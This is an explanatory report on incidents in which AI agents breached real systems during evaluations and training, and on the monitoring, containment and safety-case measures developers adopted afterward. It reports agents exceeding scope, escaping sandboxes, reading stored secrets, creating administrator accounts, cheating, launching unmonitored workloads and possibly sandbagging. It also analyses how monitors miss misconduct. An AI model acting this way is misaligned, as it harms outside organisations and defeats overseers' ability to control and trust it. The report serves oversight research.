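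Anthropic believed that the models were in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfigured test gave them access to the internet. Testing the connection from inside the environment before the first run would probably have revealed the error. All three models also believed they were still in a simulation. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real, so a company can't count on a model to stop when it reaches a real system.

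The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three breached organizations had not noticed. The fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search missed, went unnoticed for about seven months.

In the UK AISI incident, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no network barrier to contain it. The institute was relying on the model to stay within its authorised scope, and its own security team noticed when the model went outside it.

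Internet access can make a cyber test more realistic, but outsiders' safety then depends on how the model behaves, which is what the test is supposed to measure. A simulated internet, like the one in UK AISI's later supply-chain tests, removes that risk, although a model may detect the simulation.

### What developers changed

Shutting everything down took OpenAI much longer than stopping a single test. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. Some had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reportedly shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked away the weights, but on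 29 July they found another version still running.

OpenAI then rebuilt much of the environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI also removed the package service from these sandboxes and is adding tripwires and automated programs that test whether the barriers still work. It paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. A larger run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place.

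The most useful change may be to the rules for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. The rule would not have prevented the first intrusion, but an hour is short compared with the 13 hours in which agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

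Anthropic also paused some training and strengthened its security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In its disclosure, Anthropic took responsibility for the fixes even though an outside partner was involved. This matters because a developer and its partner can each assume that the other has checked the boundary.

OpenAI suggests that its other safeguards would have reduced the attacks. It reports that in preliminary tests, using its production software and instructions cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. But instructions influence what an agent chooses to do without restricting what it can access. Even if they had cut the number of attackers from 700 to 7, those 7 could still have found the credentials, since it took only one agent to do so.

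OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. The monitoring would be much less likely to catch an equally skilled model that wrote down little of its reasoning. Network alerts would still work, as they did in June and July, but someone would have to act on them.

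### Who checks the barriers

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and its internal safety group and a board committee review the fixes. The most independent published check is METR's, for which three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment apart from free computing credits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, then a much broader set, about 1,300 in all. METR estimates that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

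OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The text was far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it.

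The investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the security breach, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's fixes will work. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent investigators to examine root causes and planned countermeasures, which could take weeks or months. The most direct check of the access controls would be to let outsiders attack the rebuilt sandbox and time how long OpenAI takes to stop them.

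## What can monitoring after release establish?

A developer can enforce access controls most easily before it releases a model. After release, customers connect the model to their own files, accounts and networks, and the developer can't inspect every setup. It can still watch how people use the model if the model runs on servers it can monitor.

Monitoring after release is meant to detect both misuse, where a person asks the model for something harmful and gets it, and misalignment, where the model goes beyond what the person asked for. If a customer tells an agent to break into a hospital's network, the agent may follow its instructions perfectly, and the threat comes from the customer. An agent that deletes payroll records when asked to clear out old files harms the customer it is working for. Misuse and misalignment also need different responses. Banning an account stops a hacker, at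 least for a while, but a model that oversteps for one customer may do the same for others.

### From a flagged message to a banned account

OpenAI checks for misuse of Astra in several stages:

1. For some higher-risk uses, small classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user, and a separate check decides whether to block it.
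2. In every conversation, a fast classifier checks whether the messages concern cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks.
3. If they do, a second model reads them more carefully, decides what kind of threat they involve, if any, and blocks high-risk responses.
4. If an account's activity passes a set risk threshold, it may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer.
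5. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, have the model refuse more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban it.

Reviewing the whole account helps because a single message is often ambiguous. A question about a flaw in an old web server could come from the administrator who has to fix it. If the same account asks about servers at 200 unrelated companies in a week, that explanation becomes much less likely. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to combine several exploits into one attack. But it calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because people who defend networks do similar work. That overlap is one reason it offers vetted access.

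Some accounts belong to companies that serve thousands of people. These companies can attach a user identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one person without blocking the company's other users.

A reviewer looking for misuse mainly needs to know what the user wanted, and the user's requests are in the action log. Losing the chain of thought therefore hurts misuse monitoring less than it hurts the search for misalignment, where the reviewer often needs to know why the model did something nobody requested.

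### Stopping an action or finding it later

A system that blocks an action has to assess it using only part of the session. A system that reviews the action afterwards can take longer and use more of the record, but the damage may already be done.

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for customers runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for approval. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. Even an alert that reports a successful block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The guide therefore advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

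How much this delay matters depends on how long the harm takes. An agent can send a confidential file to the wrong person in a second, so a warning a minute later would come too late to stop it. An attack on a network may take hours or days, so a warning after several minutes could prevent most of the damage.

OpenAI's results from monitoring its own research illustrate the second case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitoring alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, well before the breach. OpenAI had expanded the system after studying that attack, so the replay wasn't a blind test. A real incident in September is better evidence. When a model reached the internet during training, the monitor flagged it within 15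 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Watching Astra at work for customers

OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to customers when it released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring covers all tool-using Astra traffic outside the company and uses a significant amount of computing. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

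The monitor reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes that the user didn't request. Customers who can't read Astra's reasoning still get some benefit from it, because OpenAI's monitor reads it for them. That benefit will shrink if Astra and its successors write down less of their important reasoning.

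What the system can do depends on how the customer's software connects to the model:

| Type of connection | Does OpenAI monitor for misalignment? | Can it stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a way to link requests in one conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a link | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The second row matters for agents because the monitor can't join separate requests into a full trajectory. It may detect an agent reading a password but be unable to connect that to an earlier instruction to leave passwords alone. The exclusion of Chat Completions in the third row probably doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim to cover all tool use. OpenAI says that interface doesn't let Astra reason and use tools at the same time, and it doesn't offer Astra without reasoning.

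A flag means that someone should check the agent's work, but it doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, some users can read an explanation, compare the agent's actions with what they wanted, and let the conversation continue. On mobile devices, or when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its data, the explanation may be unavailable and the conversation can't resume.

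Companies can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. Through the API, the reason given for an alert is at most a description of the category of concern. The alerts also aren't a complete record of what OpenAI's system checked, so a company that wants to investigate still needs its own action log.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results for the customer system, such as its recall, its false-positive rate or the number of conversations it has stopped. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. These earlier internal figures are a poor substitute for customer results because they leave out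 any misconduct the monitor missed, and because OpenAI's staff may use agents very differently from its customers.

Monitoring coverage was incomplete even inside OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that agents sometimes launched new workloads without monitoring, so OpenAI could still watch the agents but not the workloads they had started.

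### What Anthropic's records showed about GTG-1002

The best-known case of misuse reported by Anthropic shows how much a developer can learn from its customers' accounts. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state with "high confidence". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

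According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers misled Claude into treating the operation as defensive testing for a cybersecurity company. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of it independently. Many of the commands would look the same in an authorised test. A victim looking at its own network might not have known that a model was involved, or that the same people were attacking about 30 organisations. Anthropic could connect these events because it had the users' requests and the model's work from across the campaign.

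According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, and added classifiers to detect similar misuse. Some of the affected organisations could presumably check Anthropic's findings against their own records.

Outsiders had no independent way to check who was responsible, because Anthropic's public report contained no technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses or fingerprints of malicious files. Security companies often publish these so that others can search for the same attacker, though there may have been good reasons to share them privately. The 80% to 90% figure for Claude's share of the work also depends on how Anthropic divided the operation into pieces. Anthropic may have seen little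 of what the attackers did without Claude, in which case Claude's true share would be lower.

Google's threat intelligence group compares Gemini logs with forensic evidence from real incidents, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of evidence about AI-assisted hacking. The logs show what an attacker asked for, and the forensic evidence can show whether the attacker used it. The essay also describes malware, discovered by the group, that requested new code from a language model during an attack. The malware itself was evidence that the attacker had used AI.

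### Activity that developers can't see

When people download an openly released model and run it on their own computers, its developer receives no record of their requests and so can't monitor how they use it. A victim might still find traces of an attack, but the developer would have no logs to match them with.

Some customers of hosted models also have contracts that prevent the developer from keeping their data. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, the company doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them. Automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives, but some attacks become visible only over several requests. An OpenAI manager quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about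 remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

Anthropic responded by requiring business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. It expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. It now plans to soften the rule by letting companies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

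OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on the customer's servers or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem they find. The customer can investigate using its own records and choose whether to share them.

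This should work well for an honest company that wants to find out what an employee or an agent did. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because an attacker has no reason to hand over the evidence. OpenAI could still act on the signal, but its staff would have to decide whether to ban the customer without reading what they wrote.

A model can also break a task into harmless-looking pieces when no user is malicious. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after incidents in which each step could look acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Retaining data helps only if the monitor reviews enough of it together.

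One case combined several of these problems. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that Anthropic traced a blocked biology request to a reseller that served dozens of researchers in a country where Claude isn't available. Anthropic didn't retain the data from that service, and requests that Claude refused went to a competitor's model, so neither developer would have had the whole record. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks Claude was helping with write-ups of the same research.

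Finally, developers and investigators often don't hear from victims. The essay on visibility cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. If the same share of AI-assisted attacks were reported, there would be nearly seven attacks for every one reported. The share may be different for these attacks, and even victims who report one may never learn that AI was involved.

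### Will the public see less of these attacks?

The essay argues that public knowledge of how attackers use AI may shrink over the next few years, even if the attacks become more common, mainly because the best evidence comes from developers' logs. Attackers may stop using hosted models if open ones become similarly cost-effective, if safeguards make hosted ones too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the most capable model. Attackers who keep using hosted models can split their work among several providers.

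Other evidence has its own weaknesses. Criminal forums show which tools people buy, but skilled attackers rarely discuss their methods there. Investigators may recognise an AI agent by signs such as its speed, but agents may get better at hiding them. The companies that hold the most useful records decide what to publish and have commercial reasons to be selective.

Attackers were still using hosted models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some by suspected state-sponsored groups. Only one of the misuse cases involved its more capable Fable or Mythos models, and that case was not a cyberattack. This could mean that the restrictions on those models worked, that attackers didn't need the more capable models, or that Anthropic failed to detect their use. Only the last explanation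 would mean that visibility had already declined.

The essay's argument is therefore a plausible forecast, but nobody has yet measured a decline. Researchers may also find new sources of evidence. Security companies have sometimes gained access to attackers' servers and reconstructed how the attackers used AI. The essay suggests building decoy systems to attract and study AI agents, and creating a public exchange where developers, cloud companies and others could combine their records. The exchange would help most with attacks split between providers, but it wouldn't recover data that nobody had kept.

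### Why detected cases don't give a rate

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. To estimate how many malicious accounts there were altogether, one would need to know how many Anthropic could have found and how many it missed. If N is the true number, v is the share whose activity Anthropic could examine and r is the share of those that it recognised, then:

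Detected accounts = N × v × r

The count of 832 detected accounts is compatible with very different amounts of misuse. If v and r were both 80%, the true total would be 1,300 accounts, and if both were 20%, it would be 20,800. These percentages are invented, and the 832 may not include every account that Anthropic banned.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If Anthropic banned twice as many accounts the following year, misuse might have doubled, or Anthropic might have become twice as good at detecting it. One person who returned under several identities could also add several accounts to the total. Calculating a rate would require the number of accounts in use, even if the count of bans were perfect.

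The case studies in threat reports are even less representative. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel ones it has found, not typical misuse. CyberScoop concludes from the report that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. A few cases could show that a lone criminal can now do work that used to require a skilled team, but not how many criminals do so or whether the advantage has disappeared in general.

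### Auditing the sessions that raised no alarm

A developer can learn more about what its monitor misses by reading some of the sessions the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the developer has ten million unflagged sessions, reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no problems. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share of bad sessions, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. There could still be about 10,000 bad sessions among the ten million.

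The company can infer little about the monitor's recall from this result. If the monitor had correctly flagged 500 other bad sessions, those could be all the bad sessions or only 500 of 10,500, which is less than 5%. To be reasonably confident that the monitor caught at least half, the company would need to show that it missed no more than 500, which would take a clean sample of about 60,000 sessions.

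The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 sessions. Deliberate underperformance may leave no trace in the action log, in which case reading more sessions won't help.

The company could make better use of its reviewers by sampling more heavily from sessions that came close to triggering a flag. If it read 3,000 of the 100,000 most suspicious sessions and found nothing, the upper limit for that group would be about 100 bad sessions. It would still need a random sample of the other 9.9 million, since a monitor can give a low score to misconduct it doesn't recognise.

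Part of the sample should include all of an account's sessions over several weeks. An attacker who spreads the work over 50 sessions might leave nothing alarming in any one of them, so a reviewer who saw only one would probably pass it. The company can't sample sessions from customers whose data it doesn't keep, so it would have to ask those customers to run the same audit on their own records.

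## Can a release decision rest on conduct and controls alone?

When a developer can't read an agent's reasoning, conduct tests and access controls can still support releasing it for a narrow use, where it can reach little that matters. They are a weaker basis for general release, because customers then decide what the agent can reach, so the developer has to rely much more on the agent's good behaviour.

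### What a safety case contains

Industries with dangerous products set out release decisions in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes a claim about one use, divides it into premises and gives evidence for each. Critics can then say which premise they reject. A long list of good test results doesn't allow this, because readers can't tell which results the decision depends on.

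*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI took up the idea for training after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

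The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures that OpenAI thinks such a case should include:

- Graders penalise models that exploit the test environment, but can't see the chain of thought.
- Developers track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Models from the training run attack the sandbox and every service it can contact, so that staff can close the gaps.
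- Storage that nobody can overwrite holds the agents' transcripts.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required researchers to link every research job involving an agent to an approved safety case. This requirement gives the safety cases some force, but it doesn't show that they meet the standard OpenAI had called aspirational six weeks earlier.

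### A case for one cyber agent

Suppose a developer wants to offer a cyber-capable agent to vetted security teams, who will use it to find flaws in their own companies' software. Nobody can read the agent's reasoning. The developer claims that the agent, when used this way, is very unlikely to cause serious damage outside its authorised scope. That claim needs at least six premises.

| Premise | Evidence available without the reasoning | How far the evidence goes |
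|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how much damage the agent could do | Cyber tests with large budgets and filters off | Good for attacks it has completed, weak for those it has failed |
| The agent rarely tries to exceed its scope | Conduct tests and paired scenarios | Good for situations similar to the tests |
| Access controls stop it if it tries | Configuration checks and trial attacks on the sandbox | Good for the sandbox tested, weak for customers' own networks |
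| A monitor notices if the controls fail | Planted attacks, judged from the action log | Good for conspicuous acts, weak for ordinary-looking ones |
| Staff can stop the agent in time | Timed shutdown drills | Good for slow attacks, weak for instant harm |
| Customers don't misuse it | Vetting and account monitoring | Partial, because the developer can't count what it misses |

The capability premise can't justify releasing this agent on its own, because customers want the agent for its ability to break into things. That premise could be enough for a weak agent, since an agent that can't break into anything does little damage when it misbehaves. The developer should also assume that this agent can do more than it did in the tests, in case it was holding back.

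Trial attacks can provide strong evidence about access controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its training environment, reach the live internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. But these attacks test OpenAI's own environment, and a customer might connect the agent to a network where an old administrator password sits in a shared folder. The developer could exclude such cases from its claim, for example by requiring customers to run the agent in a sandbox that the developer has tested.

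Shutdown is also easy to test. Raj reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a central system that authorises research jobs, can prevent further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop a job. If Control Room fails, it denies every request. The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to intervene, so the monitor's delay adds to the total time. Control Room covers research, not customers' use, but OpenAI says it already has ways to take a model offline for customers.

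Reading the agent's reasoning would help most with the first two premises, because it might show that the agent was sandbagging or suspected it was being tested. Paired tests and repeated runs can partly replace that evidence, but both premises remain less certain than the ones about sandboxes and shutdown.

### Whether the protections fail together

No single premise has to be certain if several protections stand between the agent and serious harm. For one job, the chance of harm by the agent itself is:

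P(harm) = P(A) × P(C given A) × P(M given A and C)

A means that the agent tries to exceed its scope, C that the access controls fail to stop it, and M that the monitor and staff also fail to stop it in time. With invented probabilities of 1%, 1% and 10%, the chance that a job causes harm is 1 in 100,000.

Dividing the risk this way greatly reduces the testing a developer needs. With conduct tests alone, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs to establish a limit of 1 in 100,000, by the rule of three. Establishing the three separate limits would take about 300 clean conduct runs, 300 unsuccessful attacks on the controls and 30 planted attacks, all stopped by the monitor and staff. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the developer could be at least 85% confident that all three hold.

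The saving depends on measuring the right probabilities. The controls have to work when this agent tries to get past them, and it might try mainly when it has found a gap. If the controls then fail half the time, and the monitor misses half of those failures, the chance of harm rises to 0.25%, or 2,500 harmful jobs in a million instead of 10, even though the agent misbehaves no more often and nobody has changed the controls or the monitor.

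Greater capability could also weaken several protections at once, because a more skilled agent may be better at recognising conduct tests, finding flaws in a sandbox and making its actions look routine. UK AISI's December sandbox test is useful because it measured escape and detection together. A developer that had tested the sandbox and the monitor separately, against weaker agents, could easily have expected far fewer unnoticed escapes than the 45% that 凤凰网 reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox.

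OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that it depends less on any one. This helps less if the layers share weaknesses. A network barrier and a monitor that reads the action log are fairly independent, unless the agent can alter the log once it is through the barrier. Two monitors built from the same model are much more likely to miss the same attack. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI has called for research into which monitoring methods tend to fail together or get worse for the same reasons.

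### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gets more access, OpenAI puts more weight on alignment and on controls built into the product. By the time customers use the model, OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection.

A good argument for this order is that alignment is the only protection that goes with the model into a network the developer doesn't control. A monitor may raise the alarm after the agent has deleted files, and an access control protects only what someone remembered to restrict. OpenAI also had to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it would replace. If Astra misbehaves much less often than Sol, customers who switch might suffer less harm even though Astra is harder to monitor. But the comparison has to include severity, because a more capable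 agent can do more damage when it misbehaves.

OpenAI treated the loss of monitorability as a risk. Its system card says the company will "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that alignment generalises, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

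That commitment does not specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it. The exception also lets OpenAI go past the limit if it finds other convincing evidence of alignment. That is reasonable if the evidence is good, but OpenAI would be judging it themselves. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which is some reason to take the commitment seriously.

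### What remains without the reasoning

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that OpenAI used evidence from Astra's chain of thought to argue that Astra was better aligned, while also reporting that this chain of thought had become less informative. His objection weakens the measures of evaluation awareness and the deployment simulation, in which OpenAI judged misalignment partly from the reasoning. It does little to weaken the workplace tests or the honeypot, where graders could check what Astra had done. Mowshowitz accepts that it does not undermine results based on behaviour, though he doubts many of them for other reasons. So there is still good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol in many tests, but less evidence about why.

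The reason for the improvement matters because OpenAI needs the improvement to carry over to customers' work. In OpenAI's favour, Astra also improved on tests that the company built after Astra's training had finished. But Astra did much worse than Sol in UK AISI's simulated supply-chain test. Financial Express reports that Astra often recognised the task's scope in its reasoning during that test and exceeded it anyway. The result undermines any general claim that Astra stays within scope, but a claim limited to ordinary office work might still be sound.

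A developer could test how well conduct generalises by publishing the rate of misconduct it expects before outside evaluators run a new kind of test. If its predictions were usually close, its conduct tests would deserve more trust. If it predicted almost no attacks and the evaluators found them in a quarter of runs, it would have to narrow its claim or rely on stronger controls.

UK AISI puts more weight on oversight, saying that because alignment isn't solved, it is more important to track what agents do and to understand incidents afterwards. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful but has seen no sign that monitoring's decline will reverse by itself. Taylor has also recommended work on neglected parts of oversight, such as logging, incident response and misconduct spread thinly over many runs.

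The institute and OpenAI agree that developers need both alignment and oversight. They differ more on how much to rely on each when an agent reaches customers. If conduct in tests reliably predicts conduct elsewhere, OpenAI can accept losing some monitoring. Otherwise, monitoring and containment have to catch the failures that the tests didn't predict.

### The case for conduct and containment

Some researchers think developers should never have relied so much on written reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued after Astra's release that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety, and that strategies that depend on keeping it legible would eventually fail. On this view, a safety case based on tested barriers and observed actions would last longer than one that needs readable reasoning, which could fail with the next model.

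The evidence about written reasoning considerably supports this view. Well before Astra, models' written reasoning left out some of what influenced their answers, and a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to miss an action it would have caught without the explanation. Companies also trust staff whose thoughts they can't read, and protect themselves by limiting access and keeping records.

But an incomplete record can still be very useful. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it learned what many of the agents wanted and knew by reading their reasoning. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that a method shouldn't be broken now, when nothing can replace it, just because it will probably fail in future. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

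A safety case can therefore rest on conduct and containment and still use other evidence. The developer could design the case to hold even if the agent's reasoning is worthless as evidence, then use that reasoning to look for mistakes in the other premises. A passage that suggested misconduct would count against release, though finding none would add little support for release.

Many customers and outside testers already have to rely on conduct and controls alone. The Stack reported that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing when UK AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber runs through the interface that customers use.

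### Who answers for an agent's actions

Staff also differ from agents in that the law can punish a person who breaks into a network. When an agent does so, a court has to decide what its user or developer should answer for. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability.

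Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended. Suppose an agent copies a competitor's customer list while doing market research. Its reasoning might show that the user's instructions encouraged the copying, that the agent misread a permission, or that it understood the limit and ignored it. Those explanations point to different people and different failures. From the action log alone, the competitor could still prove that the agent took the list, but might struggle to prove whose fault it was.

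Other claims depend much less on the agent's reasoning. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta also blames a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court could examine these allegations using security alerts, internal messages and people's decisions.

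Less readable reasoning would also leave less evidence against a developer, which gives developers an incentive to let reasoning become less readable. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by making developers liable for certain kinds of damage regardless of why the agent caused it, or by requiring a developer who can't explain what the agent did to prove that its safeguards were adequate. Either rule could discourage some useful releases, and neither would help investigators learn how to prevent the next incident.

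Outside assessment could reveal problems before anyone has to sue. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations deep access to its models and systems. ITPro reports that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. These assessments cover some of the premises in a safety case that most need outside review.

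### What a model's internal activity might add

When a model writes nothing, its developer can still examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. To build a simple activation monitor, researchers collect activations from examples of harmful and harmless work, then train a small classifier to tell them apart. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the activity resembles the harmful examples.

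On OpenAI's research systems, such classifiers check the model's activity at every token and send possible problems to automated investigators, which also read any available reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The classifier could help where an action-only monitor is weakest, because deliberate and honest failures that produce the same log might still produce different activations. It also doesn't depend on the model writing anything down.

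It is hard to know what the classifier has learned. If its harmful examples all involve hacking, it may flag hacking in general, which would make it nearly useless for an agent that customers use to hack their own systems. Researchers also need examples of the misconduct they want to detect, and they may have few realistic examples of a model sandbagging without being instructed to.

Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless token in a million, independently each time, would flag about 10% of harmless 100,000-token runs. OpenAI's investigators can discard many such alarms. But if they give too much weight to innocent-looking reasoning, they may also discard a correct alarm. The activation monitor would then fail for the same reason as the monitor it was meant to back up.

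OpenAI's description of the system gives its cost and the speed of its alerts, but no recall or false-positive rate. A safety case can't rely much on the system without those figures, preferably measured by outsiders on kinds of misconduct that weren't in the classifier's training data. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that strong methods for reading models' internals will work within a year. Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's outside assessors, will analyse models during training and publish its findings, which may provide better evidence.

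### Whether to pay for readable reasoning

Developers can try to keep reasoning readable while they look for something better. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that they consider how their development decisions would affect readability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends research to protect it in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), but accepts that another safety method might be worth losing that readability. For example, process supervision, which trains a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as its answers, might make the model safer but its reasoning less reliable as evidence.

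A developer can sometimes restore readability by using more computing power. One way is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that developers could also improve monitorability by asking a model follow-up questions and giving its new reasoning to the monitor. Follow-up questions help when the model explains itself honestly, but they are less reassuring when it can shape its reasoning on request. They also take more computing power and time.

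Paying more for readable reasoning is easier to justify for some jobs than for others. A company might reasonably pay twice as much for an agent with more readable reasoning to work on a live hospital network, but not to sort photographs in a closed sandbox. Developers could offer both kinds of agent, and a safety case for high-stakes work could require the more readable one. There would then be less need to decide in general whether readable reasoning is worth the extra money.

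A developer that alone gives up performance to keep its models readable may lose customers to rivals, even when the sacrifice is justified. For this reason, The Stack reports, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wants developers to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. Redwood Research proposes verified reports on hidden computation that would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, so that a developer couldn't build up hidden reasoning in private and disclose it only at launch.

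Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed shared capability thresholds. A developer could pass each one only by demonstrating adequate safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want the first threshold to prioritise monitorability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

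Perplexity is a doubtful basis for an agreement between rivals. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds, so a developer that disagreed with the result could carry on.
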